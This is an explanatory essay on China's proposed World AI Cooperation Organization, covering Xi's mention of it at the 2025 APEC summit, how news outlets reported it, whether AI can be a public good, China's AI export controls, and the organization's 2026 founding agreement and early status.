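# Xi Jinping's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 APEC summit in Gyeongju

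## What Xi proposed at Gyeongju and where the idea came from

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed it in July 2025. Xi Jinping, China's president, promoted it on 1 November 2025 at the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. It was still only a Chinese proposal then, and Xi devoted one sentence to it. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as the Shanghai Municipal Government reported in *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

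APEC dates from 1989 and has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States, China, Japan, Russia and Indonesia. It calls them "member economies" rather than countries because Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) belong to it, according to the news site Rappler. APEC's *How we work* says that members decide by consensus, give equal weight to every member's views and take on no legally binding obligations. A leader can therefore win sympathy for a plan at an APEC summit, or a line in the closing declaration if nobody objects, but cannot commit anyone else to it. An organization with treaty members, such as WAICO, had to be set up outside APEC.

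### From the 2023 initiative to Li Qiang's speech

Chinese officials trace their AI diplomacy to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

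The full text, which the ministry published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for measures most governments would accept, such as human control over AI, testing according to the level of risk, protection of personal data, and no discrimination in the design of algorithms. China also claimed that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. More pointedly, it opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and the disruption of AI supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no offender, but the complaint fits Washington's restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

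The last paragraph of the initiative matters most for the later history of WAICO. In it, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". China was therefore already open to a new institution in 2023, and it described one in stronger terms than Xi used at Gyeongju two years later. The institution would govern AI, and governments would discuss its creation inside the UN.

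In 2024 China turned to capacity building, which means helping poorer countries with training, infrastructure and expertise. It put forward an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, and the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus.

Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual government-sponsored event in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported an audience of more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations. In remarks that Cyprus Mail (2025) carried from Reuters, Li said that countries differ greatly in their regulatory concepts and institutional rules, and that they should form a framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

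Li then warned that key resources are concentrated in a few countries and companies, and that if monopoly, controls and restrictions continue, AI will become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". Foreign reporters put the warning near the top of their stories, including the Bloomberg report quoted here, which Parwaz Radio reposted as *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens* (2025). Li also complained of too few AI chips and of limits on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States, though Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, noted that he was speaking only days after President Donald Trump had unveiled plans to cut AI regulation. The warning can fairly be read both as an appeal to governments without their own AI industry and as an objection to export controls that mainly target China.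 Xinhua, the state news agency, left it out of its English summary, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), but kept Li's offer to share Chinese experience and products with the Global South (roughly, developing countries).

For what the organization would actually do, the better source is a speech by Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, on the same afternoon. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, gave it three goals:

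- cooperation on innovation, with WAICO as a platform "connecting supply with demand" and lowering barriers to the movement of what economists call factors of production, such as capital, labour and technology;
- help for the Global South with skills and with an AI industry of its own;
- coordination of countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, out of which a "broadly agreed global AI governance framework" would gradually grow.

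Ma said that China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters because the city had a head start in AI. He also invited all willing countries to join the preparatory work. The next day, Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) repeated the headquarters plan, attributed it to "sources involved in the matter" and called the choice of Shanghai tentative.

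Ma's position on the UN differed from the one China had taken in 2023. He called the UN the main channel for governing AI and promised that WAICO would complement its work. But WAICO would be separate from the UN, and China would settle the arrangements with whichever countries wished to join. The 2023 text had pointed to talks among all UN members.

Also on 26 July, the conference issued a 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full. Its points include computing infrastructure, open-source software, shared data sets, energy use, AI in public services, safety, and training for developing countries. The plan does not mention WAICO. It relies on existing or planned institutions, with the International Telecommunication Union and two other standards bodies for technical norms, and a scientific panel and a governance dialogue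 under the UN for global discussion. The plan is also much more specific about danger than Ma was when describing WAICO. It proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace the misuse of AI services, while Ma's three goals include nothing of that kind beyond the general phrase "AI for good". Treating the plan as WAICO's work programme would therefore attribute to the proposed body safety tasks that nobody had yet assigned to it.

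### The setting at Gyeongju

Xi and Trump met in South Korea on Thursday 30 October, the day before the APEC leaders' meeting began. The talks lasted an hour and forty minutes, according to Newsday (2025), and Trump then flew home from Busan. The two governments had agreed to roll back some of their trade and technology controls for one year.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended in Trump's place, according to *Trump may have skipped APEC* (Kim, Kim and Wu, 2025). A Treasury press release, *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* (2025), places him at the leaders' informal dialogue on 31 October. The Reuters caption to the group photograph of 1 November, the day of the WAICO speech, also lists him for the United States; it appears in The Star's *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as Apec summit wraps up* (2025). The same caption shows that other members also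 sent officials below their top leaders, with ministers representing Mexico and Peru and a deputy prime minister representing Russia.

Still, Trump's absence shaped the coverage. Analysts had expected Xi to use the meeting to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. He did so on the Friday by defending free trade and stable supply chains, and turned to AI on the Saturday.

### The text of 1 November

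The leaders met in two sessions, on 31 October and on the morning of 1 November, and Xi raised WAICO in the second. His speech at that session, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), contains three proposals, on digital development, green development and inclusive growth. The first takes up two paragraphs, one about data and open-source technology and one about AI.

The AI paragraph has four sentences. Two are general statements that AI should contribute to the well-being of people everywhere and that its development should be "beneficial, safe and fair". The third, 35 words long in the official English, is about WAICO. Xi said that China "has proposed" the organization. He hoped that it would provide the international community with "public goods on AI", roughly, AI resources open to every country, through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and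 technological standards.

In the foreign ministry's English translation, "has proposed" refers to July, so Xi was promoting an existing plan. The Chinese verb, *changyi*, has no tense and could equally have been translated as "proposes". The Chinese list of fields also ends with *deng*, which often means "and so on". The English version omits this word, which makes the list look complete.

Xi's three fields are the ones in Ma's third goal, almost word for word. But Ma's version in July included a global governance framework that would grow out of them, which Xi did not mention. Xi also left out Shanghai, the relation to the UN and the invitation to take part in the preparations, and he said nothing about powers, budget, members or a starting date. Some of these omissions are to be expected in a short speech with three themes, but the most senior endorsement WAICO had yet received was still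 vaguer than the account a deputy minister had given three months earlier.

The fourth sentence contains the only offer to his audience. Xi said China was ready to work with all APEC members to raise AI literacy (the Chinese text specifies that of the general public) and to narrow the "digital and AI divide", the gap between places that have computing power, data, models and skills and places that lack them. He made this offer in China's name and did not connect it with WAICO. He did not ask any leader to join the organization or ask APEC to endorse it. An endorsement would have needed American consent because APEC decides by consensus.

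### The speech and the news reports

Most readers outside China learned of the speech from Reuters. In the version that The Star published as *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), Xi was pushing for "a global body to govern artificial intelligence", which could "set governance rules". That goes beyond what Xi said. Governments that cooperate on rules may only compare their laws or draft a common text, but a body that sets rules has authority of its own, and Xi claimed none for WAICO. Reuters had some grounds for "govern" as a guess at Beijing's eventual aim, since in 2023 China had asked for an institution to govern AI, and Ma had spoken of a global framework.

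Reuters also called these Xi's first comments on the initiative. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai agrees that no top Chinese leader had formally made the proposal before. This is true of WAICO by name, but Xi himself had launched the 2023 initiative, which included a line about an institution.

Reuters quoted Xi as saying that the organization would make AI a "public good for the international community". In the official English text, the organization would provide public goods, but AI itself would not become one. The discrepancy probably began in translation. Reuters was quoting remarks published by Xinhua, and its other quotations from Xi closely match the Chinese text but differ from the foreign ministry's English. Li Qiang had said in July that AI should become an international public good.

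Other outlets changed the story further as they shortened or rewrote it. Reuters had written that the United States "has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies". *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), a shortened version in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, leaves out the United States' rejection and describes China's initiative as one "to regulate AI in international bodies". Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that Xi had called for a global body to regulate AI, though he did not use the word "regulate" in the speech.

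Chinese officials also shortened the speech, but they cut different parts. The summary of the session by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2025), kept the proposal and the reference to public goods and omitted the three fields of cooperation, including governance rules.

Reports disagree about when Xi proposed WAICO. A Reuters round-up in GDN Online places the proposal in his "closing remarks", while Hairsine (2025), in *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*, places both the AI proposal and the announcement of the next host city at the "closing ceremony". Xi spoke twice that morning. He proposed WAICO in his Session II speech, and he also gave a short address at the handover of the APEC chair. Hunan Daily (2025) describes the handover as part of the same session, which explains why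 reporters treated the two speeches as one. According to the ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Announces that China will Host the 33rd APEC Economic ...* (2025), Xi used the handover address to list AI among the priorities for the coming year, alongside a regional free-trade area, connectivity and the digital economy. The summary does not mention WAICO.

In that second address, Xi announced that the leaders would meet in November 2026 in Shenzhen, the technology and manufacturing centre next to Hong Kong. APEC members had known since their 2024 summit in Peru that China would host in 2026, for the third time, so only the city and month were new. The host has some influence over what the forum discusses. South Korea had used its year to put AI cooperation and ageing populations on the agenda. China took over that influence for 2026 while it was still looking for founding members for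 WAICO.

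## What it means to call AI a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily shut others out. A storm warning on the radio meets both conditions, because another listener takes nothing from the rest and the station cannot stop anyone with a receiver from hearing it. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, can also serve one more person without loss to the rest, but its owner can exclude anyone who has not paid or joined. A bag of rice meets neither condition, so it is a private good even if one believes everybody should have rice.

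"Public good" is an economic term, not a synonym for "good for the public". Sellers cannot charge people whom they cannot shut out, so markets supply too little of a public good, and the textbook remedy is for governments to pay for it. When the benefits cross borders, as with a *global* public good, each government is tempted to let the others pay.

### AI as a public good, and "public goods on AI"

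News reports on the Gyeongju speech merged the claim that AI itself is a public good with the claim that an organization would supply "public goods on AI", the wording of the official English version.

The English version of the July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity". An unofficial translation of the Chinese text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says more cautiously that AI "can also be" such a good. The ministry's wording is false for every model that a company keeps on its own servers and rents out, whereas "can also be" expresses a hope about what governments and companies might choose to do.

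Xi's phrase at Gyeongju was narrower, because it referred to providing particular goods. His Chinese text has *tigong rengong zhineng gonggong chanpin*, word for word "provide artificial intelligence public products"; *gonggong chanpin* is a standard Chinese term for public goods. The Chinese has no equivalent of the English "on", so the phrase could cover goods made of AI, such as a free model, as well as goods about AI, such as a common standard.

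The Chinese text is also vaguer about who the provider is. China is the only subject in the sentence, while in the English the organization is the provider. Xi named China explicitly in his keynote speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), saying that it "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He then cited a UN resolution, two Chinese programmes for international cooperation and the campaign for WAICO, all of which are diplomatic products.

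### Five cases

The two tests give different answers for different parts of AI.

| | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone easily shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technical standards | No | Not if the text and the necessary patents are free | Public, otherwise club |
| Open-weight models | No | Not after release | Public after release |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
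| Training places for officials | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Safety research | No | Not after publication | Public if published |

A technical standard gains value as more people adopt it. But standards bodies can charge for the text, and patent holders can charge for technology that the standard requires. In a small example of restricted access, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) put its English translation of China's action plan behind a member login, even though any number of people could read the file without diminishing it.

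An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. One person's copy leaves no less for anyone else, and once thousands of people hold copies, the developer cannot take them back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the full weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the software. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026). At one byte each, they fill 1.6 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The machines needed to run the model are therefore not a public good, even though the file is. Publishing one version also does not oblige the developer to publish the next.

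Computing power is not a public good, because a chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access to anyone. This is still true when the owner rents it out over the internet. Training courses also have limited places, and the host chooses who gets them. However, what an official learns on a course can spread freely afterwards, and a course posted online for everyone would be a public good, since one person's use would not limit another's and nobody would be excluded.

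Safety research comes closest to a textbook public good. Any laboratory can use a published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model, and if the method prevents an accident that would have crossed borders, countries that paid nothing for the research are safer too. Some findings are dangerous to publish, though, because attackers can use a description of how to break a safeguard. Researchers may share those findings only with people they trust, which makes the findings club goods.

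Computing power and skills make up much of the AI divide, and a declaration cannot turn them into public goods, because someone has to pay for every chip and every place in a training course.

### The argument for shared access

Chinese officials and scholars rarely set out their case step by step, but it has four parts:

1. AI's benefits should reach all countries.
2. A few countries and companies hold most of the capability.
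3. Export restrictions and markets leave poorer countries short.
4. States should therefore supply access jointly.

Few governments would dispute that the benefits of AI should be shared. In July 2026 Xi spoke of the danger of "creating new historical injustice in AI". *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a summary of a study by China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, adds that China has told the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era. But harmful uses spread along with the beneficial ones. A model that finds security holes for a health ministry can also find them for a criminal, and nobody can recall published weights. China's own commerce ministry has warned that non-state actors could get hold of AI that writes malicious software, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry's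 answer is to hold back a limited set of dangerous technologies and leave most of the rest free. That works for a specialised hacking tool but less well for a general model that is good at programming, because its useful and dangerous skills are largely the same.

China is right that AI capability is concentrated in a few countries, but it is one of them. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) put China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 177 billion US dollars) in 2025 and counted over 6,200 Chinese AI companies. The Zhongjiao institute replies that China shares what it has. It says that Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models are available worldwide without geopolitical conditions, whereas American open models such as Llama serve to lock users into a company's products. The contrast with Llama is partisan, but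 NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) notes that American companies keep most of their models closed.

The claim about restrictions is weaker as an account of why poor countries lack AI. The chip controls China resents most are aimed at China. Elsewhere, lack of money, electricity and trained staff would hold users back even if Washington lifted every control. Markets have also spread AI more than the argument allows. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gained ground abroad through lower prices and improving capabilities. Chinese officials reply that export controls damage trade well beyond their target. When the Biden administration issued a new rule in January 2025, the commerce ministry said it "severely obstructs normal trade exchanges between countries", according to Global Times (2025),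 a state newspaper. They gained a better example in 2026, when the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns shortly before the Shanghai conference, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The suspension showed that a foreign government can cut off a rented model overnight, which it cannot do to weights already on a user's own machine.

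Someone who accepts all this may still doubt that states need to act jointly. Economic theory supports joint funding of standards and safety research, where each country gains from the others' work and is tempted not to pay. It gives much less support to a new organization for handing out chips or course places, which one government can give directly to another. Joint supply also gives influence to whichever member contributes the most models and money. China answers that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo, and that strategies, rules and standards need many parties. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, gave a more practical answer. According to bne IntelliNews, three Brazilian ministries said that members would use the organization to coordinate strategy, share good practice and do scientific work together, including on open-source systems.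 The economic argument supports sharing knowledge in this way far more strongly than it supports aid.

### What China has given and what it has kept

In the July 2026 speech Xi promised developing countries three things over the next five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars;
- AI application cooperation centres with six groupings: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia);
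- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system based on AI, in 30 countries.

He gave no figures for funding or computing power, and no size or opening date for the centres. The training offer is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if China spread them evenly over 130 developing countries.

MAZU is the item closest to a public good. China decides which countries receive it, but once a national weather service broadcasts a warning, everybody within reach can take shelter. It is also already in use. A Chinese report on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) says that the system works well in Pakistan, Djibouti and Nigeria, and that a weather official from Côte d'Ivoire had more confidence in six joint projects with China after seeing MAZU at the conference.

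Xi made all three promises in China's name the day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed, and he gave WAICO no part in carrying them out. The package is ordinary bilateral and regional aid. It is evidence of modest Chinese generosity, but not yet of states jointly supplying access.

Open-weight models support China's case much better. Xinhua counts more than 10 billion downloads of them. That figure includes repeat downloads, and Xinhua does not say how many came from poorer countries, but anyone with suitable machines can use the models. At the conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it billed as the largest open model in the world. But companies, not the state, publish these models, and free weights also help them win users abroad. The companies could stop releasing them if it no longer helps their business or if Beijing tells them to.

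Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne, citing Reuters. The Trivium China Podcast, produced by a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, described a move to restrict how far China's open models "can travel abroad".

The draft controls of 16 October 2026 were milder than that. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Officials took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since publication. According to Rong, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's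 ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it but qualifies by rank.

The exemption for technology already in the public domain frees DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max from the licence requirement, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model. Trade law here follows the economists' distinction. The rule is sensible, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

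For a new model that has not yet been released, however, Xie and Huang report that the ministry includes open-sourcing among the exports that will get an automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing. The burden is light, but it gives the state a checkpoint just before release, which is the last chance to keep a model from becoming a public good. Companies may also continue to serve foreigners through apps, websites and programming interfaces without an export licence for the model. Those customers can use the model but don't have a copy of it, so the supplier can still cut them off.

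Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who call the controls necessary for national security and no obstacle to exchange. The ministry says that they target no country and that most AI technology stays freely exportable. These defences are reasonable, and American officials could defend their own controls in nearly the same words. In July Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". After October, it is harder for China to present its dispute with Washington as one between openness and restriction, because both governments restrict exports and disagree about how far the restrictions should go.

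### Help for poorer countries, or a bid for markets and influence

In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, Jiang (2026), who teaches at Fudan University, accepts the offer as presented and argues that AI should be a public resource for common development instead of a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries. Brazil's ministries also describe WAICO as a way to narrow gaps in access. Xinhua reports similar praise from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Thailand and Cambodia, but all four were guests at the event, and Xinhua paraphrases them together.

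Foreign reporters mostly saw the proposal as part of a contest for influence. Vaid (2026), writing for the German broadcaster DW in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described Xi as practising AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. bne IntelliNews saw Beijing presenting itself as an alternative rule-setter, and ANSI had found an "ambition to shape global AI governance" in the 2025 action plan. Xi's words at home lend this reading some support. In 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must achieve superiority in AI, according to the summary in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AsiaOne observes that the October draft could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive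 transfers.

If China is seeking influence, the weather warnings are no less useful in Djibouti, and most aid donors want something in return. The motive matters more to China's claim that it is supplying *public* goods, because influence depends on being able to give to some and refuse others. According to the ministry's explanation of the draft controls, technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making will receive "more convenience and support". The ministry has not said what that means in practice, but easier access for members than for outsiders is characteristic of a club good, even if any state can join.

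## What kind of organization was proposed and founded

Governments create international bodies for very different jobs, and the name "cooperation organization" could cover at least four kinds:

- A regulator can bind its members and check whether they comply. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites in countries that have accepted its safeguards.
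- A standards body writes technical specifications, which governments and companies mostly adopt by choice.
- A development agency pays for training, equipment and advice in poorer countries, as the UN Development Programme does.
- A forum for talks brings governments together but leaves every decision to them. APEC is one.

A regulator needs duties written into a treaty and a right of access to whatever it inspects. A standards body needs technical committees and a procedure for approving texts, and a development agency needs a budget. A forum needs only a meeting schedule and a few staff. Some organizations combine several of these roles. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, writes standards and hosts an annual AI summit.

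By this measure, the organization Xi described in one sentence at Gyeongju was mainly a forum, since cooperation on strategies and rules requires no power to enforce them. Xi also listed technological standards, which are the work of a standards body, though cooperation on them might only mean agreeing on a common position before an ITU meeting. The phrase "public goods on AI" suggested a development agency, but Xi mentioned neither a budget nor regulatory powers.

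In July 2025, Ma Zhaoxu spoke of "connecting supply with demand", which describes a broker that introduces buyers to sellers. That role fits none of the four kinds, and China has a lot of AI to sell. Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* that Ma wanted the new body to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. That would have made it more of a standards body, but the three goals in the official text of Ma's speech do not include this task.

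### The signing and the launch

China took almost a year to turn the proposal into a treaty. On 17 June 2026 the government said at a press conference that it was speeding up preparations, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. The occasion for the press conference was a white paper on global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the day of the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join, as Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

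The ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before the annual AI conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories included deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, an Indonesian coordinating minister and an official from the Russian president's office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended as a guest.

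Xi opened the conference the next day, the first time he had attended it in person. He presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South and predicted that it would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Xinhua headlined its report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Whether WAICO is the first depends on the definition. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental grouping now tied to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, dates from 2020, but it is not a separate treaty organization open to every state.

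The word "creates" was also premature. Signing a treaty normally shows that a government intends to join it, and the treaty takes effect only after enough governments have given their final consent. Two days after Xi's speech, Sun and Zhou (2026) reported for Xinhua in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the agreement had laid the legal basis for WAICO's "formal establishment", so WAICO had not yet been formally established.

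### What the founding agreement contains

Chinese officials and state media have summarized the agreement but left out most of the terms that would show how WAICO works. Sun and Zhou give the fullest account. They list the subjects the agreement covers (purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership) but don't give its provisions on structure, decision-making or membership. In the table, "not found" marks terms for which no public statement had been found by early December 2026. The treaty may well contain these terms, and they may have been published.

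| Subject | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai |
| Aims | International cooperation and global governance on AI; "beneficial, safe and fair" development |
| Organs | The agreement covers them; details not found |
| Voting | The agreement covers decision-making; the rule was not found |
| Funding | Not found |
| Secretariat | Not found, apart from the seat |
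| Joining | China welcomes all countries; formal conditions not found |
| Entry into force | Not found |
| Relation to the UN | Follows the purposes of the UN Charter; not a UN body |
| Duties on safety, testing or military use | Not found |

The phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" in the agreement's aims is the one Xi used about AI at Gyeongju. The agreement also lists global governance as an aim, which Ma had mentioned in July 2025 but Xi had left out in November. On paper, WAICO is therefore somewhat more ambitious than the body Xi described to the APEC leaders.

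Sun and Zhou's unnamed sources described three areas of work. The first, which has priority, is capacity building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is matching supply with demand, along with shared open-source projects and "AI+", Beijing's label for using AI throughout the economy. The third is supporting the UN, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation.

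That programme does not include standards, although they were one of Xi's three fields. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. It comes from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest that members may want different things from WAICO.

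The July programme therefore describes an organization that would act as a forum and a broker, though its purpose is that of a development agency. WAICO would need money to become a real development agency, and officials have announced no budget. The Zhongjiao institute, in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, claims that it will have a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure, rules for classifying the risks of large models, and joint responses to AI attacks that cross borders. These features would make WAICO much stronger, but none of them appears in the accounts by the foreign ministry or Xinhua, so they are probably the institute's hopes rather than terms of the treaty.

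WAICO's members are to respect "sovereign equality", according to Sun and Zhou, but this does not guarantee each country one vote. The members of the International Monetary Fund are also sovereign equals, and their votes depend largely on the size of their economies. If WAICO works by consensus, any member can block a decision, but China will probably have the most votes if they are allocated by contribution.

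In the public summaries, officials describe safety as an aim but mention no obligations, such as a duty to test a model, report an accident, admit inspectors or limit the military use of AI. Moscow's summary of the aims adds "ethical" and "trustworthy" to "safe", as Sputnik (2026) reported in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, but those words create no specific duties. Sun and Zhou's sources say membership will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development, which leaves room for necessary limits, but they name none. On this evidence WAICO is not a regulator, although the unseen text could still allow its members to adopt binding decisions later.

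Members also remain free to work with anyone else. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Governments therefore give up little by joining, but signing is also weak evidence of their loyalties.

### From signature to operation

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Its decision contained no reservations. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

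Only 29 countries had signed on 16 July, so governments that signed later evidently received the same status. The signing procedure seems simple: CCTV News (2026) reported that in late July several governments signed through their ambassadors in China, and Vietnam through a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy when there is no ambassador.

Russia followed on 18 November, the day the APEC leaders began to gather in Shenzhen. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian news site Vesti. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. States normally send such notices to the depositary, which keeps the treaty, so China is apparently the depositary as well as the host of the headquarters.

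These are the only two final consents on record. In November, Guo spoke of a "preparatory process" and of making WAICO operational, but he did not name a secretary-general or give a date for a first meeting. By early December, no report of a members' meeting or a WAICO project had come to light. WAICO has yet to deliver anything after four and a half months, though that is not long for a new treaty organization. The aid that Xi promised in July is from China, not WAICO.

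### Why create another body?

China argues that AI governance is fragmented, that existing groups exclude most countries, and that a new organization would connect the separate efforts. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, makes the first two points, saying that governance lags behind the technology and that developing countries are seriously under-represented.

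Fragmentation in AI governance is easy to document. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes a crowded few weeks of meetings in June and July 2026. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in France. UN members held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the ITU also held its AI summit. Shanghai hosted the AI conference and a series of APEC digital meetings. China is not alone in complaining about fragmentation. In 2024 a UN advisory body devoted a chapter of its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, to gaps in global AI governance.

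Most developing countries had no seat at the G7 summit, where leaders discussed AI over lunch with executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. France did invite India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

If the aim is to give every country a voice, the UN already does this better than WAICO. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO and two months before Xi promoted it at Gyeongju. When the Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, it was open to all 193 UN members, and companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. WAICO has 38 signatories, which leaves 155 UN members outside, although by their own choice, since China says any country may join.

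The claim that WAICO would join efforts up is the weakest of the three. Another organization adds to the fragmentation unless the others agree to work through it or with it, and the official accounts say only that WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN and regional bodies. WAICO also lacks the most important country, the United States, which has not signed its agreement. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Washington did send a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue, so there is at least a channel for contact.

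A better case for WAICO is that a permanent organization with staff and money could train officials and help ministries install AI systems, which neither the UN's scientific panel nor its Dialogue exists to do. The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, and its first report assessed the evidence on risks and economic effects, among other subjects. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicize the panel's work. Some participants in a Brookings discussion found the Dialogue abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years.

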